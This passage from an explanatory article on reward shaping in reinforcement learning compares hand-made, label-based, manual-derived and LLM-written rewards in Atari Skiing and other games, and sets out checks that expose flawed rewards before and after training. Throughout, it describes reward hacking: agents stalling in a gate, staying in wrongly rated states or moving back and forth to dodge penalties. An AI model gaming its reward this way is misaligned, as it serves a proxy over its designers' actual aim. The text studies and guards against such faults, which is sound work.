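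The agent was therefore optimising a learned proxy, with no term that tied it directly to the game score. Unlike RUDDER's rewards, synthetic returns don't have to add up to the game's total. Their scale is also arbitrary, because doubling c and halving g doubles the agent's reward without changing the model's predictions. The paper gives no guarantee that the best policies are the same under this reward as under the game score.

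In Skiing, the proxy probably resembles a bonus for passing gates. Contributions are measured against the average, so an agent playing at its usual level can expect about zero from continuing, and more if it steers better. It gains nothing by stalling to delay a large penalty, and with γ = 0.99 it has a reason to reach the next gate quickly. An agent could still find a state with a high synthetic return and try to stay there to collect it on every step, as agents have done with other learned rewards. The model would then overpredict the reward at the finish, and training would correct it, but only if the agent got there.

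The result was also hard to reproduce. The published curves show the best four of 40 runs, each with different settings, and the paper reports large differences even between runs with similar settings. One possible reason is that the screen shows the number of gates not yet passed. If the baseline can predict the whole gate penalty from this number at the finish, nothing is left to credit to earlier states.

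### How much data each method needed

The agents with hand-made rewards trained on far fewer frames. The table converts each figure to continuous play at 60 frames per second.

| Agent | Frames | Continuous play | Game score | Input | Help specific to Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and speed reward | 20 million | 4 days | −6,530 | List of objects | Added rewards and selected inputs |
| Gate bonus | 40 million | 8 days | −3,204 | Images | Reward read from the game's memory |
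| C-DQN | 200 million | 39 days | −3,697 | Images | Discount factor tuned to suit it |
| MEME | About 390 million | 75 days | Above the human reference | Images | None |
| Synthetic returns, best runs | 1.5 to 6 billion | 10 months to 3 years | About the human reference | Images | Settings searched on this game |
| Agent57 | 78 billion | 41 years | −4,203 | Images | None |

The frame count for synthetic returns is a range because the paper doesn't state how many frames make up a step. Its 1.5 billion steps would be 1.5 billion frames at one frame per step, or 6 billion at four. The lower figure is more likely, because the same paper reports that Agent57's best run needed 43.5 billion steps to reach the human score. At four frames per step, that would be 174 billion frames, more than twice the 78 billion that Badia and colleagues report as the average of their runs.

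The figures for the first three agents are the full length of training, while the others are the frames needed to reach the human score. The agents with the flag and speed reward trained for 20 million frames and never reached that score on average. The figure for synthetic returns also leaves out the unsuccessful runs. The search would have taken 60 billion steps if each of the 40 runs had lasted 1.5 billion, but the researchers stopped the less promising ones early.

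The first two agents also started with information that the others had to discover. A list of objects gave the positions of the flags, and the gate bonus marked the event that mattered. Agent57 and MEME had to learn both facts from the screen and the score, with methods that also had to work in 56 other games.

C-DQN and the agents with the gate bonus make the closest comparison. Both learned from images, used settings that suited Skiing, and were tested without sticky actions. C-DQN trained on five times as many frames and scored about 500 points lower. The hand-made reward's advantage is much smaller here than in the comparison with Agent57, which trained on nearly 2,000 times as many frames as the gate-bonus agents. Even the fivefold advantage is uncertain, because the agents used different learning algorithms and the gate-bonus agents' score leaves out their worst games.

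The frame counts don't include the designer's work, such as testing the flag reward alone, which led Delfosse and colleagues to add the speed reward.

### Rewarding progress in language models

Language models that solve mathematical problems face a similar delay. A solution may run to thousands of words, and in the simplest form of training, the model is rewarded only at the end, for a correct answer. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang, Setlur and colleagues (2025) divide the solution into blocks and add a reward for each one, equal to the change in the estimated chance of eventually getting the answer right. If a block raises that chance from 40% to 60%, the model earns 0.2, and if the next block lowers it to 30%, the model loses 0.3. As in RUDDER, the changes add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first, so the model can't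 gain by going back and forth between a good idea and a bad one. They report that this training used tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, about 1.5 times as efficiently as training on the final answer alone.

Estimating the chance of success takes a lot of computation because it can't be determined from the text alone. One method is to have a model finish the solution several times from the same point and count the correct answers. With 16 attempts and a true chance of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so a change of 10 points between two blocks could easily be noise. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) recommends measuring the chance of success with a different model from the one in training. A very strong model might solve the problem after almost any step, and a very weak one might never solve it, so with either model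 the estimate would hardly change between a useful step and a useless one.

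## Who writes the added reward, and how to check it

Hand-made rewards save an agent a lot of practice in Skiing, but someone has to design them. Researchers have tried getting them from a person who judges the agent's play, from the game's printed manual, and from language models that write the reward as code. Each source needs different knowledge and goes wrong in different ways. Before training, a designer can find many of the faults with a few lines of arithmetic.

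### Labels from a human operator

Xiao and colleagues had a human operator watch recordings of the agent's play and label states and actions as good or bad. The operator doesn't need to be an expert or choose any numbers, and can answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording. Before training, the operator gave 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, all on random play, and then added more every 30 games. Bad labels outnumbered good ones by about five to one.

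Even thousands of labels cover few of the screens an agent encounters, so a neural network learns to predict the labels. It makes ten predictions about actions and ten about states, each learned from a different sample of the labels. If either set of ten disagrees too much, the program ignores that set. Otherwise the agent gets 0.2 points for choosing the action the network rates best, and 0.1 for reaching a state the network rates good.

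Early in training the network has seen few labels, and the agent may find a state that the network wrongly rates as good and stay there. The incentive to stay is strong in Bowling. At γ = 0.99, receiving 0.3 points on every step forever is worth 30 points, while a whole game earns at most 20, because it has at most 20 throws and reward clipping limits each throw to 1 point. Xiao and colleagues therefore added a penalty that cancels the network's reward when two successive states are nearly the same. This discourages standing still, but an agent that moves back and forth changes the screen and might avoid the penalty.

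Skiing is less vulnerable to this fault. Clipping turns the time penalty into −1 per step, so a skier who stays in a "good" state and collects the full added reward of 0.3 still loses 0.7 points per step until they finish.

Over five runs, the agents averaged 187 in Bowling, compared with about 154 for a human expert and 70.5 for Double DQN, a DQN variant less prone to overestimating values. In Skiing they averaged about −4,400, close to the human score. The label network can also play alone by always choosing the action it rates best, but it scored lower than the full agent in Skiing.

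In further tests in Bowling, agents trained with labels on actions alone still beat the human expert, but agents trained with labels on states alone never reached a high score. With one prediction instead of ten, the average score fell below the human's. These tests reused labels from the main experiment, so they don't show how much the results depend on the operator.

### Rewards from the game's manual

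*Read and Reap the Rewards* replaces the operator with the game's manual. One language model searches the manual for answers to questions such as what happens when the player hits an object. A second model uses those answers to output yes or no on whether the player should hit that object to win. During play, the agent gains 5 points for touching an object marked yes and loses 5 for touching one marked no.

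For Skiing, the program also had to find the objects on the screen without help. Its detector sometimes merged the skier with a tree, so the agent received no penalty for the collision, and sometimes missed a flag next to the skier, so the agent received no reward. Skiing has a plain white background, so it should be one of the easier games for a detector.

Contact is also a poor measure of success in Skiing. A skier can pass between the flags without touching either, and hitting a pole loses time. The reward therefore favours hitting a pole unless the detector draws a single box around the whole gate. None of the general answers that the first model found in the manual mentions the gates, so any reward for flags had to come from the questions about particular objects.

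The size of the added reward may matter more than *Read and Reap the Rewards* suggests. The paper states that any value between 2 and 50 should lead to the same behaviour, because most algorithms clip rewards. But if the program clips the sum of the game's reward and the added reward, adding 5 to a time penalty of 7 gives −2, which is clipped to −1, the same as the penalty alone. Adding 50 would give +1 after clipping.

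The paper shows its Skiing result only in a plot. The text describes the result once as 60% better than random play and once as 60% better than a baseline. If the agent's score is 60% closer to zero than random play's, it is about −6,800. The paper also mentions a 50% gap to Agent57, which would put the score at about −6,300. Both estimates are close to the −6,530 that Delfosse and colleagues' guided agent scored.

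The other three games had their scores delayed until the end, and the program read the objects' positions from the game's memory. The table shows scores without and with the manual's reward. A2C is an older algorithm related to PPO, and R2D1 is a version of R2D2 that runs on one machine.

| Algorithm | Tennis | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −23 → −5 | 452 → 580 | 2 → 14 |
| PPO | −23 → −6 | 204 → 253 | 2 → 9 |
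| R2D1 | −23 → −1 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 2 → 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 → 0 | 708 → 1,000 | 2 → 38 |

Every score improves, but some figures need careful reading. A second table in the paper, which averages three runs, lists A2C's Breakout score as −4.5 instead of 14. A negative score is impossible because Breakout never takes points away. Agent57 could have scored 0 in Tennis by avoiding rallies. Even 38 points in Breakout is low, since an agent with the game's ordinary, immediate rewards scored 290 in another experiment.

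### Reward code from language models

A language model can also write the whole reward function. *HackAtari* tried this in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, picks up divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and has to surface for oxygen. The researchers wanted a more peaceful agent that rescued divers. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 the definitions of the game's objects and a short description of the game, and it wrote these rewards:

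| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Touching a diver | +0.1 |
| Destroying an enemy | +0.05 |
| Touching an enemy | −0.1 |
| Touching an enemy missile | −0.05 |
| Oxygen at 20 or below | −0.05 per step |
| Oxygen at 10 or below | A further −0.1 per step |

The reward for destroying enemies works against the researchers' aim. An agent that picks up 10 divers and never shoots earns 1 point, while one that ignores the divers and destroys 30 enemies earns 1.5. The model had followed its instructions, because the game description listed blasting enemies as part of the goal. The code also gives no reward for bringing the divers to the surface.

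*HackAtari* trained three PPO agents for 10 million frames each and reports a learning curve but no final scores. It concludes that the reward was useful because the agents learned from it. To find out whether the agents became more peaceful, the researchers would have to count rescued divers and destroyed enemies.

Newer methods have the model revise its code after seeing how agents perform. In the loop described by *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model writes several candidate rewards, the program trains an agent on each, and the best reward becomes the starting point for the next round. The survey reports that such rewards match or surpass those of human experts. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Eureka, a well-known method of this kind, for redundant rounds and resource-intensive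 evaluation. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to writing one reward for a whole task, so it has the model divide the task into short subtasks.

The search would require a lot of training in Skiing. If the model wrote ten rewards in each of five rounds, and an agent trained on each reward for 40 million frames, as the agents with the gate bonus did, the search would take 2 billion frames. That is about five times as many as MEME needed to pass the human reference without any reward written for Skiing.

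The table compares the sources by what they need and where they go wrong.

| Source | What it needs | Likely fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's code | Object positions or memory values | Wrong sign, target or balance between terms | Skiing: −6,530 and −3,204 |
| Operator's labels | Someone who can judge play, and thousands of labels | Wrong predictions for unfamiliar screens | Skiing: about −4,400; Bowling: 187 |
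| Manual | A clear text and a reliable object detector | Missed objects; contact mistaken for success | Skiing: roughly −6,300 to −6,800 |
| Language model's code | Object definitions and an accurate statement of the aim | Rewards for something the designer didn't want | Seaquest: learning curve only |

### Checks before training

The easiest check is to imagine a few runs, calculate the reward each would get, and compare their ranking by reward with the ranking the designer wants. The runs should include a good one, a careless one and one that makes no progress.

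The example below applies this to the flag reward, with a minus sign added because the published formula is probably missing one. If the flags are 30 pixels apart, a skier in line with the gate loses 30 points per step. The average loss per step is 45 points on a clean run, because the next gate is usually further to one side, and 60 points on a straight run. The training reward also includes the game's own rewards.

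| Run | Game score | Training reward, plain total | Training reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 500 steps | −3,333 | −25,833 | −5,133 |
| Straight down, 450 steps, 15 gates missed | −10,500 | −37,500 | −6,676 |
| Stops in the first gate until the time limit | −30,000 | −165,375 | −4,000 |

The run in which the agent stops has the highest discounted total, so this check would have caught the problem before training. The undiscounted totals rank the runs in the same order as the game score, so a designer who compared only those totals would have missed it. The comparison therefore has to use the discount factor the agent will train with.

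A run along the edge of the course would also expose the wrong sign in the printed formula.

The next check is to calculate what the agent earns by standing still in the best place or by repeating a loop. In the example, a skier who stays in the gate loses 36.67 points per step, including the time penalty, while one who keeps skiing loses 51.67. At γ = 0.99, saving 15 points on every step is worth about 1,500 points. Finishing would end the losses, but from 500 steps away that is worth only about 24 points. This check would also have caught the stopping agent, and it needs no complete runs.

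A progress reward that restarts correctly at each gate passes this check, but the game's own reward can still make stopping worthwhile. With a progress reward of 5 points per step and two missed gates, stopping gives a higher return than continuing during about the last 50 steps. To find this problem, the designer has to include a run that misses some gates and stops just before the finish.

### Checks on trained agents

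Some faults appear only when an agent trains on the reward. If the reward has several terms, training without each one in turn shows what that term contributes. For Delfosse and colleagues' reward, this means training agents with the flag term alone, the speed term alone, both terms and neither. With three runs of each at about seven hours per run, the comparison takes 84 hours of computing. The agent with the flag term alone would have stopped in the gate, as theirs did, so this check would have revealed the problem, but only after training.

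Training without an added reward term can also show that the term does harm. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares PPO agents trained with and without a bonus for unfamiliar screens. In Skiing, the agents with the bonus scored worse, averaging −14,781 against −12,243 without it, a difference equivalent to missing about five more gates.

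The designer then has to judge the agents by the original game score, over several training runs. One test game would be enough to reveal a skier who stands in a gate until the time limit. Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3,300 points, similar to the spread among Delfosse and colleagues' guided agents, three runs with each of two rewards give a standard error of about 2,700 points for the difference in average score. Reducing it to 1,000 points, the equivalent of missing two gates, takes about 22 runs with each reward. A designer who tries many rewards and keeps the best also needs new runs to measure how well that reward works.

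Finally, someone should watch the agent play. A viewer would notice the stopping skier within seconds, and could also see whether an agent that scores 0 in Tennis is playing rallies or avoiding them. *VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic et al., 2025) partly automates this step. A model that processes video describes the agent's behaviour, and a language model uses the description to revise the reward. But watching ordinary play can miss flaws, as with the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle and looked competent until researchers changed the game.

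### Designing rewards by trial and error

Designers often skip the calculations and change the reward until the agent does better. Delfosse and colleagues added the speed reward this way, after seeing the agent stop. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that experts tend to judge how good each state and action is by itself, while the agent maximises the total reward over time. The closeness reward in Skiing has this fault, because being between the flags is good at any one moment but staying there is not.

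The same work found that a reward tuned with one learning algorithm and one set of parameters can work poorly with others. The gate bonus could have this weakness because it relies on discounting to make the agent hurry.

Published rewards have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to rewards from research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

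In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) invited non-experts to write rewards for simulated robots. The non-experts' rewards were worse than the experts', and PPO agents trained on them often failed.

### Fading the reward out

If a fault gets past the checks, the designer can still limit its effect, for example by reducing the added reward during training so that the agent learns from it early on but finishes on the game's own reward. Chen and colleagues tested this with their bonus for unfamiliar screens. In Skiing, agents with the fading bonus averaged −11,094, compared with −11,595 for otherwise similar agents with a constant one, a difference equivalent to one missed gate. Xiao and colleagues also considered fading, but found that constant weights worked well.

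Fading also depends on the agent keeping its skill once only the game's reward remains. This is doubtful in Skiing at γ = 0.99, because the game's reward gives the agent little reason to steer and can favour stalling. The designer would need to raise the discount factor as the added reward fades.

A potential-based reward needs no fading because it leaves the best policies unchanged from the start, but it also doesn't remove the incentive to stall. In robot experiments by Lee and colleagues, methods with this kind of guarantee often did worse than training on the added reward alone.

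### Requiring the agent to keep its game score

Another approach is to use the added reward only as long as the agent's return on the game's reward doesn't suffer. Chen and colleagues train two policies at the same time, one on the game's reward alone and one on

(1 + α) × game's reward + added reward

The program compares how well the two policies do on the game's reward. If the policy with the added reward is behind, α rises and the game's reward counts for more; if it is ahead, α falls. The policy trained on the game's reward is used in place of the best possible policy, which would be the ideal comparison but isn't known in advance.

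Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and, in most games, about 49 million frames per run. Averaged over the games, a randomly chosen run with the constraint beat a run trained on the game's reward alone 65% of the time. A run with the plain bonus beat a run on the game's reward alone 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Runs with the constraint beat runs with the fading bonus 59% of the time.

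A constant bonus is hard to set because it can help in one game and hurt in another. It raised agents' scores from 0.2 to 2,280 in Montezuma's Revenge but lowered them from 13,416 to 3,972 in James Bond. The constrained agents scored 2,485 and 15,352 in these games, higher than agents with or without the bonus.

The Skiing results are less clear.

| Training | Game score | Human-normalised score |
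|---|---|---|
| Game's reward only | −12,243 | 38% |
| Constant bonus | −14,781 | 18% |
| Constant bonus, game's reward rescaled | −11,595 | 43% |
| Fading bonus | −11,094 | 47% |
| Bonus, with the two policies kept similar | −8,987 | 64% |
| Bonus with the constraint | −9,238 | 62% |

Agents trained with the constraint scored about 3,000 points higher than agents trained on the game's reward alone. But agents whose two policies only had to stay similar, with no requirement on the game's reward, did slightly better, so the constraint may not explain the gain in this game. All six scores are well below those of the agents with rewards written for Skiing, and a bonus for unfamiliar screens gives the agent no information about gates.

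The constraint also protects the discounted return rather than the game score. Chen and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which can favour stalling in Skiing. Raising α doesn't help, because it multiplies the time penalty and the gate penalty by the same factor.

Lee and colleagues use a similar method for designers' rewards, but require the agent to do at least as well on the task as one trained on the added reward alone. How demanding this requirement is depends on the added reward. In Skiing, an agent trained only on the gate bonus would score about −3,200, which is a demanding standard. An agent trained only on the flag reward would stand in a gate, and almost any other policy would do better. Lee and colleagues report that their method reached expert-level performance in simulated robot tasks, even with rewards written by non-experts.

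A drawback of both methods is that the program has to train two policies. In Lee and colleagues' version, each policy collects only half the experience, although both learn from all of it. Chen and colleagues also got less consistent results with a different novelty bonus. In the racing game Enduro, their method couldn't fully suppress that bonus, and the agents scored poorly.

### When the game score is wrong

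Fading out the added reward, potential-based rewards and constraints all assume that the game's reward is correct. If it isn't, they preserve the wrong objective. Fading removes the designer's correction by the end of training. A potential-based reward can't change which behaviour is best under the game's reward, so it can't make rescuing the joey in Kangaroo better than punching monkeys if punching earns more.

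A constraint on the game score can rule out the behaviour the designer wants. Chen and colleagues' agents averaged 6,092 points in Kangaroo on the game's reward alone. A constraint requiring that score would have pushed Delfosse and colleagues' guided agent, which scored 4,050, away from the policy that reached the joey. A designer who wants something other than a high score has to measure it separately, for example by counting rescues, and use that measure in the checks and the constraint.
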